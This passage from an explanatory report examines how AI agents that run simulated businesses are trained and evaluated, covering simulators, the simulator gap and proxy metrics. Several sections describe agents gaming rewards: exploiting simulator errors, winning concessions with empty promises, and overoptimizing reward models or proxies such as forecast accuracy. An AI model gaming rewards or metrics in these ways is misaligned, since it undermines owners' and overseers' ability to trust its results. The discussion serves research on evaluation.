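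This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real firms, but its assumptions mostly favour the AI. The agents have enormous memories, update their beliefs correctly and start with at least one theory that fits the data they will see. They also get as many periods as they need, whereas the company has 72 weeks. More time and outcomes would not help them, because all the outcomes come from plans they already prefer.

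In the model, a human manager can restart the search by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue. The paper assumes that people can sense what their picture of the market leaves out and that current AI cannot, and it acknowledges that some colleagues object to this. Even a manager with that ability may not use it, because the rational choice in the model is to leave the existing business alone if it makes enough money.

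## Simulation: many outcomes in compressed time

A simulator lets an agent try plans that a real company would never risk. In the pricing example above, the agent never found out that charging by usage would earn more than subscriptions. A developer could have the agent run a company on usage pricing for 72 simulated weeks and read the final cash within an hour. But the figure is only useful if whoever wrote the simulator knew how customers would react to usage pricing, which the real company has never tried.

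At one hour per run, 100 simulated companies running side by side would produce about 877,000 outcomes a year, while one real company produces 0.72. Comparing two prices in week 10 takes 9,000 runs, which would finish in less than four days. The runs would still cost money, because the language model has to make every decision. GPT-5.6 Sol's best CEO-Bench run cost $153, and at that price 9,000 runs would cost about $1.4 million.

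### What goes into a simulator

A simulator is a program that stores a company as a set of numbers and calculates each week from the one before. It needs five parts:

| Part | What it does | Example for the 72-week company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Records everything that carries over to the next week | Cash, customers, staff, prices |
| Hidden variables | Hold the parts of the state that the agent can't see | How satisfied each customer is |
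| Response rules | Set how the state changes after an action | Which customers cancel after a price rise |
| Random events | Add luck | A rival's launch, a server failure |
| Score | Turns the run into an outcome | Cash at the end of week 72 |

The rules that determine how a simulation responds to an agent can be very simple. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models by having them run a simulated vending machine. For each product, GPT-4o first picks a usual price, usual daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to the price. Suppose a drink usually costs $2 and sells ten cans a day, with an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent raises the price by 20% to $2.40, sales fall by 30% to seven cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, adds random noise, and rounds the result.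 Each morning the agent learns what sold, but it has to work out the numbers and adjustments behind those sales itself.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next day. Most runs took five to ten real hours and about 25 million tokens. A computer can calculate the sales equation almost instantly, so language models reading and writing must have taken up nearly all of those hours.

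### The market in CEO-Bench

The software company in CEO-Bench has a much more detailed market. Chen and colleagues divide its potential customers into 26 groups with different budgets, standards and reactions to advertising. The simulator also draws each customer's preferences at random around what is typical for the group.

A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for its price. Suppose a customer requires a quality of 50 points at $30 a month and 80 points at $50, and rates the product at 70. At $30 they subscribe. If the agent raises the price to $50, the product is ten points short, and they cancel unless a cheaper plan suits them. But customers reconsider only on their billing day, every 30 days, so the price rise causes no cancellations until then.

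Other effects take longer and work through several mechanisms. If the agent cuts spending on support, complaints stay open longer and customers gradually become less satisfied. The simulator stores satisfaction as a moving average, so a bad month lowers it much more than a single bad day. Unhappy customers lower the company's reputation in their group, and the same advertising then brings in fewer new customers. Cancellations damage the reputation further, and some of the damage spreads to related groups. The agent sees sales, cancellations, support records and posts on a simulated social network, but it can't see satisfaction or reputation directly.

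Rivals make the problem harder because each new launch raises the quality that customers require by a random amount. The increase can be larger if the company has recently made big improvements for all customers, because the rival copies 20% to 50% of those improvements. After a broad improvement of ten points, for example, the next launch could raise the required quality by two to five points. Rivals are slower to catch up with improvements made for a single group.

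In words, the calculation that connects all this to the score is:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments due today + revenue from advertisements in the product − servers and computing − support − product development − advertising and sales leads − research

The costs start at once and most of the income comes later, so cash after a month can be a poor guide to how a run will turn out. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent its $1 million down to about $626,000 by day 30, but it later reached $12.6 million.

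### Suppliers that believe what they read

Fixed rules produce nearly every response in CEO-Bench. In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson used equations to simulate customers but a language model to simulate suppliers. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, the program looks up the business, and GPT-4o writes a reply the next day. The agent can therefore ask about products and terms that the designers never thought of.

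Chen and colleagues object that a simulated supplier of this kind can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might ask for half price on the promise that it will soon own 500 machines. A real wholesaler would want a deposit or a signed contract, but a language model may agree because it has no money at stake and may have no record of whether the agent kept its last promise. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but the objection is serious for training, because an agent rewarded for empty promises will learn to make them.

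According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs's later version, Vending-Bench 2, adds adversarial suppliers, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds. It also runs for a full simulated year and scores the agent only on its money, whereas the first version also counted unsold stock. Tougher suppliers probably make persuasive emails less effective, but such emails may still work better than they would in a real business.

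An agent can learn the patterns in a simulation's fixed rules, even though it can't change those rules by persuasion. When business customers in CEO-Bench negotiate, their first counter-offer is below the most they would pay, and each later one moves closer to it. If the most a customer would pay is $100 and the first counter-offer is $60, the next might be $80, then $90. An agent that notices this should keep refusing until just before the customer gives up, regardless of what it writes in its messages. Real buyers who notice this tactic may go elsewhere or tell their colleagues.

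| | Fixed rules | Language model as supplier or customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same action, same situation | Same response, apart from random events that a seed can replay | The response may vary |
| A proposal nobody planned for | No effect | A reply that may or may not be realistic |
| What the agent can exploit | Regular patterns | Gullibility |
| How to find the weakness | Read the code | Try many messages |

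Fixed rules seem better when researchers want a reproducible score. A language model is probably necessary for practice at negotiating, but then the program should record promises and penalize the agent for breaking them. Chen and colleagues use a different safeguard. A score for how each group reacts to the agent's social media posts affects how many new customers arrive, but only within set bounds.

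Agents don't always learn from repeatable feedback. *FM-Bench* (2026) has language models manage a football club for 20 simulated years, in a deterministic world where no language model judges the results. None of its 15 models learned the hidden market prices, even after repeated feedback.

### Forty-five thousand years of practice

The best-known successes of simulated experience came from games. From 2018 to 2019, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the team video game Dota 2. By playing against copies of itself, the system accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months. This was equivalent to some 500 million games, each lasting about 45 minutes and taking around 20,000 actions. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

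Even with that much play, OpenAI Five depended more on points for progress during the game, such as collecting gold and defeating opponents, than on who won. This was because its developers discounted future rewards. At first, a reward lost half its weight for every 46 seconds of delay. The developers later extended this half-life to about five minutes, but even then a reward at the end of a 45-minute game had only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start.

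Three features of games that companies lack made this possible. First, OpenAI Five trained in the same game in which it was tested, so what it learned about the rules stayed true. Second, restarting a game took almost no resources. Third, copies of the system could play its opponents, so the opponents improved as it did. A copy of an AI chief executive can play a rival company, but the simulation needs another source for customers' behaviour.

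Developers have also begun to train language-model agents in simulated workplaces. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and over 2,500 records. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), its researchers used it to train the open-weight model GLM 4.6 with GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier. The share of new tasks the model completed rose from about 25% to 37%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that practice in one artificial workplace helps in others. But an agent can finish each of these separate support tasks in one session, and the outside tests were also artificial, so the result is weak evidence about how well an agent could learn to run a company for 72 weeks.

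Researchers have so far used business simulators mostly to test agents. Pan and colleagues present training as a future use for Business Arena, their simulated import shop, and have built two tools that would help with it. One traces each gain or loss to the sourcing, pricing or service decision behind it. The other saves the entire state of a run, including the agent's files and memory, so that researchers can return to that point and try something else.

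Saving and restarting could greatly reduce the number of runs needed for credit assignment. To compare the two prices in week 10, a developer could save the company's state at that point and continue it once with each price, keeping the random events and later decisions the same. The luck of the other weeks then cancels out, so about 63 pairs of runs are enough, instead of about 4,500 runs per price. As with paired seeds, the reduction would be smaller in a realistic simulator, because the two companies would diverge.

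### How a 1% error grows over 72 weeks

These outcomes all come from the simulator, and a plan may perform differently in the world. This difference is called the simulator gap. A small error in the simulator's weekly rules can produce a large gap, because each week starts from the previous week's results.

Suppose a week's profit is always between zero and $10,000, so the most the company can earn in 72 weeks is $720,000. Suppose also that in any one week the simulator has a probability e of sending the company into the wrong situation, perhaps by keeping a large customer who would really have left. After that, every remaining week's profit could be wrong by up to $10,000. An error in the first week can spoil 71 later weeks, an error in the second can spoil 70, and so on. Adding these up gives

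largest total error ≈ e × (71 + 70 + … + 1) ≈ eH² ÷ 2

in units of one week's maximum profit. With e = 0.01 and H = 72, this is about 26 weeks' profit, or $259,000. The error grows with the square of the horizon:

| Horizon | Largest error at e = 0.01 | Share of the maximum profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 weeks | 0.7 weeks' profit | 6% |
| 72 weeks | 26 weeks' profit | 36% |
| 144 weeks | 104 weeks' profit | 72% |

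To guarantee a total within 1% of the maximum, the weekly error would have to be below about 0.03%, and nobody knows customer behaviour that precisely.

This is a worst case because it assumes that every error distorts every later week as much as possible, always in the same direction. In practice some errors cancel out, and others fade when the customer involved would have left a month later anyway. The formula also overcounts slightly, because a run can go wrong for the first time only once. Correcting for that reduces the 26 weeks to about 20. If a simulator's profit estimates for two plans are off in the same way, it can still show which plan is better.

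In another respect, the bound is too optimistic. Developers can measure e only in situations for which they have data, and an agent may put the company in a situation the data don't cover. If every firm in the records raised its prices by less than 10% a year, developers have no data for checking the simulator's response to a 60% rise.

### Agents find the mistakes

Training and searching for the best plan widen the gap, because they favour plans that do better in the simulator than they would in reality. In the vending machine simulation, suppose GPT-4o sets a snack's elasticity at −0.5 when it should be −1.5. The simulated agent can raise the price by 50%, lose only a quarter of its sales and increase its revenue by 12.5%. In a real machine, the same price rise would cut sales by three-quarters and revenue by more than 60%. GPT-4o may have made the opposite mistake for another product,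 but the agent will soon stop stocking that one. The machine has only 12 slots, and a successful agent will tend to fill them with products whose numbers are wrong in its favour.

Comparing more policies in a simulator increases how much it overstates the earnings of the apparent best. Suppose a developer compares 24 policies that would each earn $1 million in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one independently, with a standard deviation of $200,000. The best of the 24 will appear to earn about $1.39 million on average. With a thousand such policies, the best will appear to earn about $1.65 million on average, although it is no better than the rest.

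Engineers who train robots in simulation reduce this problem by varying uncertain parts of the simulator between runs, such as friction or an object's weight, so that the robot can't rely on any one value. The company's developer could vary price sensitivity and the strength of rivals in the same way. An agent that does well across the range is less likely to depend on a single mistake in the simulator, but it may be overcautious. The method also doesn't account for customer reactions that the developer didn't think to include.

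The rival's strength, for example, greatly affects results. When Chen and colleagues weakened the rival in CEO-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better, and without a rival it did much better. They see this as a useful way to adjust the difficulty. It also means that the finding that "most models lose money" depends partly on how strong the designers made the rival.

### A fixed plan that beat every model

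The rule-based program that finished CEO-Bench with $15.8 million, ahead of every model, sells to only one of the 26 customer groups. It charges $12, $25 or $55 a month depending on the plan, and never changes these prices. As long as it has more than $100,000 in cash, it spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It also adjusts support to the number of customers and server capacity to recent use. It does no market research or negotiating.

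The agents may be weak managers. They could write code, query 19 tables of company data and change their plans every week, but a fixed plan still did better. Any of them could have chosen to serve one group at steady prices.

But the program had several advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of prices, customers, spending and cash limits on seed 42, then chose the program's settings from among them. The models played on the same seed, but started every run without having seen that economy. The program also seems to have had information that the models lacked. It placed its advertisements in the channel with the highest yield in the simulator's own table, while the models had to infer the yields from sales records. Three of the weaker models put less of their money into the best channel than random choice would have.

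The people who wrote the program also knew how the simulator works. They had built a market in which rivals copy targeted improvements more slowly than general ones. The program spends $6,000 a day on targeted improvements and $200 on general ones. A founder in a new market does not know how that market works in this way.

The result therefore probably reflects both weak agents and a simulator that is easy to tune for. Two tests would help separate these explanations. One is to run the program unchanged on new seeds without the advertising table, and the other is to give each model 24 practice runs, with notes carried over from one to the next. If the program's lead disappeared, that would mean most of it came from tuning. Until someone runs these tests, the $15.8 million is best read as proof that much more money was available in that economy than the models earned. It is a firmer reference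 point than Chen and colleagues' estimated upper limit of $2.2 billion, which assumes success with all 26 groups at once and then cuts the total by about half for friction.

Pan and colleagues offer a fairer comparison. Their best hand-written strategy for the import shop used only information that the agents could see, and it continually updated its estimates of demand from sales. It ended with $436,000, while the best model averaged $188,000. These researchers also knew the simulator well, but because the agents had access to the same facts as the strategy, the gap is stronger evidence that the agents are weak.

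### Checking a simulator against the world

Developers can check whether a simulator rewards what they meant it to reward. Pan and colleagues did this by keeping the market fixed and comparing sensible behaviour with neglect and with attempted shortcuts. The sensible policy did better in all five areas they tested. For example, prices that covered all costs earned $50,300 more than extreme mark-ups and $108,400 more than prices close to cost, and careful replies to customers earned $5,600 more than generic ones.

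Those tests rule out some easy ways to cheat, but they don't show that the market is realistic. Public signals in Business Arena have a correlation of 0.97 with the hidden ranking of product opportunities, and few real shopkeepers are likely to have market data that accurate.

Historical data make simulations more realistic, up to a point. Business Arena takes its products, supplier prices, minimum orders and delivery times from real Alibaba.com listings. Han and colleagues use 132 months of real economic and industry data for their simulated lender, and disguise the dates so that models can't recognise a particular crisis. They also asked two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience, to check that the accounts were consistent and that cash, debt and equity changed in realistic ways. But historical records show only the results of decisions that firms actually made.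 A simulator must also estimate the results of other decisions, such as how investors would have responded if a firm had asked for twice as much money.

A stricter historical test would start the simulator with a real firm's position in some past year, enter the decisions its managers made, and compare the simulated sales with the real ones. The developers would have to set all the parameters without using that firm's results. This would still test only ordinary decisions, but it would expose a simulator that gets those wrong.

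Simulations can also be checked against human players, but very few people have played company simulations. Backlund and Petersson had one person run the vending machine for five hours. That person ended with $844, compared with an average of $2,218 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, roughly 11 times what Claude Fable 5 earned, but that figure is not a human player's actual score. Researchers would learn more by testing 20 experienced shopkeepers and 20 people who had never run a shop. If the shopkeepers did no better, the simulator would probably be measuring something other than shopkeeping skill.

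The most convincing way to check a simulator is to run the same agent in it and in a matching real business. Andon Labs is better placed to do this than almost anyone. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines, installed in company offices to extend the simulated tests to the real world, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its office shop. Anthropic's employees talked the agent into selling at a loss, which could not have happened in the first simulator, where customers were equations and could not ask for a discount. But the real and simulated businesses had different stock, customers and tools, so nobody can calculate from these trials how far the simulator's profits were off.

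A matched test could compare weekly sales without waiting for a final outcome. Before opening a real machine, the developer could simulate its first 12 weeks a thousand times, with the same agent, products and prices, and publish the range that contains 90% of the simulated sales figures for each week. If the simulator is accurate, real sales should fall inside the range in about 11 of the 12 weeks. Such a test would take only three months and one vending machine, but published examples are hard to find for company simulations.

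## Proxy metrics: early measurements in place of the outcome

Twelve weeks of real sales can expose a bad simulator. The company's owner also wants to use them to judge a decision, such as offering a free trial, without waiting for the cash figure in week 72. Early sales would then be a *proxy metric*, an early or cheap measurement used in place of the outcome. Statisticians call this a surrogate. Cancer researchers often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

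A short experiment might show that free trials bring in 100 more subscribers by week 12. To know how much those subscribers will add to the company's cash in week 72, the owner needs evidence from companies that have already finished.

### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. Their method needs two data sets. The older one contains early measurements and final outcomes, but need not show who received the treatment being tested. The other comes from the new experiment and contains the early measurements and who received the treatment, but the final outcomes are not yet known.

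Suppose the owner has records of 500 software companies that completed 72 weeks. A regression on these records finds that each extra subscriber at week 12 predicts $400 more in final cash, and each extra percentage point of monthly cancellations predicts $30,000 less. The owner then offers free trials at 20 of 40 new companies, chosen at random. By week 12, those 20 have on average 100 more subscribers than the others, but their cancellation rate is half a point higher. The estimated effect of free trials on final cash is

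100 × $400 − 0.5 × $30,000 = $25,000

This estimate is right only if three assumptions hold:

- **The groups are comparable.** The 20 companies with free trials must resemble the 20 without them. Random assignment takes care of this, apart from chance differences.
- **The early measurements capture the whole effect.** Free trials must affect final cash only through subscribers and cancellations at week 12. If they also give the company a reputation for being cheap, which forces it to cut prices in week 50, the index misses that loss.
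- **The old relationship still holds.** A company with given figures at week 12 must end up with the same cash on average as such companies did in the old records.

The owner can't use these data to check the assumption that the early measurements capture the whole effect, because neither set contains both the free trials and the final cash. Athey and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction if the outcome has no upper or lower limit.

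### Nine years of employment from 18 months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, 4,405 people had access to the programme and 1,040 did not. The outcome was their average employment rate over the next 36 quarters, or nine years, and the programme raised it by 6.4 percentage points.

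The researchers then set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and applied it to the early results from Riverside. The table compares the index with assuming that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
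| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the programme's long-term effect to within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the full results were available. The average effect over those six quarters was almost twice the long-term effect, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded.

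But somebody using the index in 1990 would not have known that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, which looks precise but is badly wrong. The standard error accounts for chance variation in the samples, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the long-term results. One quarter of early data left 5.2 points of the programme's effect unexplained, while six quarters left only 0.4. The old relationship did not hold exactly, since people in Riverside later had a statistically significant employment rate gap of about one point below people elsewhere with the same early record. The index still came close, perhaps because the difference affected both groups in Riverside and so partly cancelled out.

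Employment is also easier to predict than final cash. The employment outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. The company's early cash may even be a misleading predictor of its final cash, as it was in Claude Fable 5's best run of CEO-Bench.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-term results. Such a library seems sensible for job training, since governments run many similar programmes.

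### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Large websites have far more completed trials to learn from. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test versions in total, to see whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days.

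Their index predicted each user's 63-day average from the same measurement over the first 14 days. It reached the same statistical conclusion as the full test about 95% of the time. That figure overstates the index's accuracy, because about 79% of the full results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time.

Decisions about launching new versions are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed the full test, and these made up 65% of all the versions that passed it. None of the versions selected using the index was significantly harmful in the full test.

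Saving seven weeks per test may justify missing a third of the good versions. Netflix would need to run about 1.5 times as many two-week tests to find the same number of improvements, and the shorter cycle leaves time for up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra tests are probably worth running if they cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

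The index worked under very favourable conditions. All the tests changed the same kind of feature in one product, and the researchers could train the index on a similar test or on the same users' earlier behaviour. They also had 200 completed tests to check it against. For a later proxy, Netflix chose 123 past tests because they resembled the future tests it wanted to judge, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

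Few companies have such a collection of long tests, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that positive short-run effects rarely turn negative later. They also found that the short-run version of a long-run measure is often hard to beat as a proxy. For example, this week's daily users can stand in for daily users in six months.

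The exceptions the experts named are worrying for companies: changes to content quality, pricing experiments, and games that get more money from players but then lose them. In one test, Facebook switched off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

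### What a new kind of company lacks

An agent that runs a software company makes many choices of these kinds, since it decides about prices, quality and how hard to press customers for money. The workshop participants also warned that simple proxies can perform poorly for new products and radical changes. The owner has nothing like Netflix's 200 completed tests.

Researchers could use records of human-run companies to estimate how well early metrics predict outcomes, but the same relationship may not hold when an AI runs the company. A human founder with 500 subscribers in week 12 has probably talked to many of them and knows why they joined. An agent might reach the same number through heavy advertising, then lose most of those subscribers by week 30.

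Simulated companies could supply thousands of completed runs. But an index built from them would reflect the simulator's rules, so any mistake in how simulated customers behave would carry over to its predictions for the real company.

The owner could also learn from the agent's own completed runs, which would be the most relevant evidence but the slowest to collect. Suppose ten companies have finished, and their subscriber counts at week 12 have a correlation of 0.6 with final cash. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about −0.05 to 0.89, so the proxy could be excellent or useless. With the same correlation across 100 finished companies, the interval would narrow to 0.46 to 0.71. But an owner running ten companies at a time would need almost 14 years to finish 100, and the agent would be long out of date by then.

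Proxies are more promising for decisions that the company can test on its own customers. With 20,000 customers, the agent could try two welcome emails and see within a year how each affects cancellations. By repeating such tests, it could build a small collection like Netflix's. These tests would not help with one-time decisions, such as which market to enter.

### When the proxy improved and patients died

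The best-known warning about proxy metrics comes from medicine. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its doctors first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, which were the proxy, and then randomly assigned those for whom it worked to continue the drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

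In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out a condition that a good proxy must meet. Once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

This *Prentice criterion* is the formal version of the assumption that the early measurements capture the whole effect. For the trial to meet it, patients with the same number of extra beats would have needed to have the same risk of death, whether or not they were taking the drug. The drugs evidently affected survival in some other way, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms in damaged hearts.

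Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the outcome, as the number of extra beats did with death, may not meet this condition. The correlation can mislead even if the treatment has no hidden side effects, because a third factor may cause both the proxy and the outcome. For example, a badly damaged heart can produce extra beats and also fail, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage.

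The company could make the same mistake with a training course for customers. Suppose 80% of the customers who take the course renew their subscriptions, compared with 40% of the others. The agent pays 100 more customers to attend and expects 40 extra renewals. But if the course has no effect, and keen customers are just more likely both to take it and to renew, the agent will get no extra renewals. Sigerson and colleagues describe this problem on online platforms, where people with more free time are more active now and more likely to stay.

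Statistical adjustments don't reliably remove the bias from unrecorded causes. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, researchers compared the true effects of more advertising with estimates from ordinary user records. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the surrogate index to data with unrecorded causes, but any such correction needs further assumptions.

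### Discounts that raise sales and lower profit

Suppose the software company charges $50 a month and spends $20 a month serving each customer. At full price, 1,000 customers join in January and stay all year. A discount for the first three months attracts more people. When the discount ends, fifty of them stay at full price and the rest leave.

| Price for the first three months | Customers who join | First-month sales | Profit over the year |
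| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $360,000 |
| $40 | 1,500 | $60,000 | $373,500 |
| $30 | 2,200 | $66,000 | $349,500 |
| $20 | 3,500 | $70,000 | $283,500 |
| $10 | 8,000 | $80,000 | $43,500 |

Every price cut raises first-month sales. A small discount also raises the year's profit slightly, but at a price of $30 the profit is lower than without a discount, and at $10 the company loses most of it. The company gives up money on customers who would have paid full price, and at $10 it also loses money on every customer who leaves.

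An index built from the records of companies that never offered discounts would not capture this. At those companies, each dollar of first-month sales corresponded to $7.20 of profit over the year. At the $10 price, the index would predict a profit of $576,000, more than 13 times the real figure.

First-month profit would have been a safer proxy here. It is $30,000 at a price of either $50 or $40, falls to $22,000 at $30, and becomes a loss of $80,000 at $10. But an agent judged by first-month profit would have no reason to prefer $40, the best price over the year, to $50, and it would gain by cutting the support team. Chen and colleagues designed discounts in CEO-Bench with a similar trade-off. Discounts can help win or keep customers, but they directly reduce revenue and don't improve the product.

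Even when a short-term target does no harm, it may not help. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of customer targeting, a surrogate index calculated after only one month gave almost the same estimate of the effect on 18-month revenue as the real figures did. But a policy that the researchers optimised directly for revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

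### Training an agent on a proxy

Rewarding the agent for monthly sales is riskier than using sales only to monitor the company, although it would provide 16 scores per run instead of one. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually say more simply that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

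The discount table shows how this happens. Few managers in the old records would have charged $10 for a service that costs the company $20, so first-month sales were a fair guide to profit. A training algorithm makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that raise its reward, so it will move the agent from $50 to $40, where profit improves, and then on to $10. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training itself changes how the company gets its sales, and the old relationship between sales and profit no longer applies.

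Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then either selected answers that a smaller model scored highly or trained a language model to produce them.

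The imitation's score kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then usually fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the judge's score followed roughly

judge's score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and it grows with n. α measures how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that benefit. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would give only two-thirds of the peak score, although the imitation would rate that answer higher. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a different formula.

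Larger imitations and more training data improved the results. The experiment used models from 2022, and its "true" judge was itself a model, so the exact numbers may not apply to human judges or companies.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and counted an answer as good only if their scores broadly agreed. This nearly eliminated the decline when they selected among sampled answers. But Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such models can share the same errors, in which case a bad answer can get high scores from all of them. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues observed a similar decline in newer methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

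For the company, several proxies would be safer than one. An agent rewarded only when sales, renewals and customer satisfaction all look good would have less reason to charge $10. But if the owner learned how each proxy relates to the final outcome from companies that never offered deep discounts, those relationships might not hold for a company that does. The owner would have to keep updating the proxies as the agent's behaviour changes, and that takes new final outcomes, which arrive 72 weeks late.

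### Forecasts as a measure of strategic skill

Researchers also use proxies to judge whether an agent is good at strategy in general. In CEO-Bench, the agent must predict each week the company's cash four weeks later. One run can therefore produce more than 60 forecasts with known results, but only one final cash figure.

Chen and colleagues compared five of their 16 models on forecasts from the first four weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which did well in the simulation, made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The researchers take this as a sign that the better models understood the simulated world and its delayed effects more deeply.

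That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If forecasting were unrelated to success, the two successful models would still have the smallest errors by chance one time in ten. The comparison also omits every model in the middle of the ranking and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-best run.

The measure may also partly reflect bankruptcy itself. Chen and colleagues report errors as percentages. If these are percentages of the actual balance, a $50,000 error counts as 5% for a company with $1 million but 50% for one with $100,000. A model running out of money would then look like a bad forecaster even if its errors in dollars were ordinary. Comparing errors in dollars across all 48 runs would be a better test.

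Forecast accuracy would be a poor reward for training, because the easiest way to predict next month's cash is to do almost nothing. A company that buys no advertising and wins no customers has a very predictable balance. Chen and colleagues measured planning by counting how often agents wrote the word "if" in their notes, and the two successful models used it more. This measure has a similar weakness, because an agent rewarded for it could write "if" more often without planning better.

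### Scoring the plan instead of the firm

*Beyond Black Boxes* used proxies to evaluate AI advice to human managers. In December 2024, 976 managers each wrote a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success and then revised the plan. They were randomly assigned to work alone, with access to GPT-4o, or with access to a system of three AI strategy assistants built on the same model. Two experts and two AI models rated the plans, and none of the start-ups was founded.

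The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI help than among managers who worked alone:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Three assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Quality according to experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Quality according to AI models (1 to 5) | +0.10 | +0.04 |

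Which system looks better depends on the proxy. Managers' own estimates favour the three assistants, while the experts' ratings favour plain GPT-4o. Changes in the managers' estimates were also only weakly correlated (0.17) with changes in expert-rated quality. Among the 113 participants with doctorates, the three assistants raised the estimated chance of success by 8.4 points without a detectable gain in quality.

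The 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience did improve with the three assistants, by 0.42 points on the experts' scale. Their confidence also rose, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 in the full sample. The researchers describe this as improvement without inflated confidence, but the trial can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. The improvement in quality was also only just statistically significant, and these managers were one of several subgroups.

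The experts' ratings are probably the best of these measures, but nobody knows how well they predict profit. In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit at real firms and detected no average gain from an adviser built on GPT-4. The two trials differed in too many ways for this result to show that the experts were wrong. To test the ratings directly, researchers could have experts rate several hundred business plans before the firms open, then compare the ratings with the firms' profits a few years later.

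## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Experts who can rate a business plan before the firm opens could also rate each decision as the agent makes it. The agent would then get 72 rewards per run, most of them within hours, instead of one cash figure in week 72. Developers can also calculate such rewards from a formula they write or a model that predicts the final cash.

| Method | What the developer needs | Reward for the decision in week 10 | Main weakness |
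| --- | --- | --- | --- |
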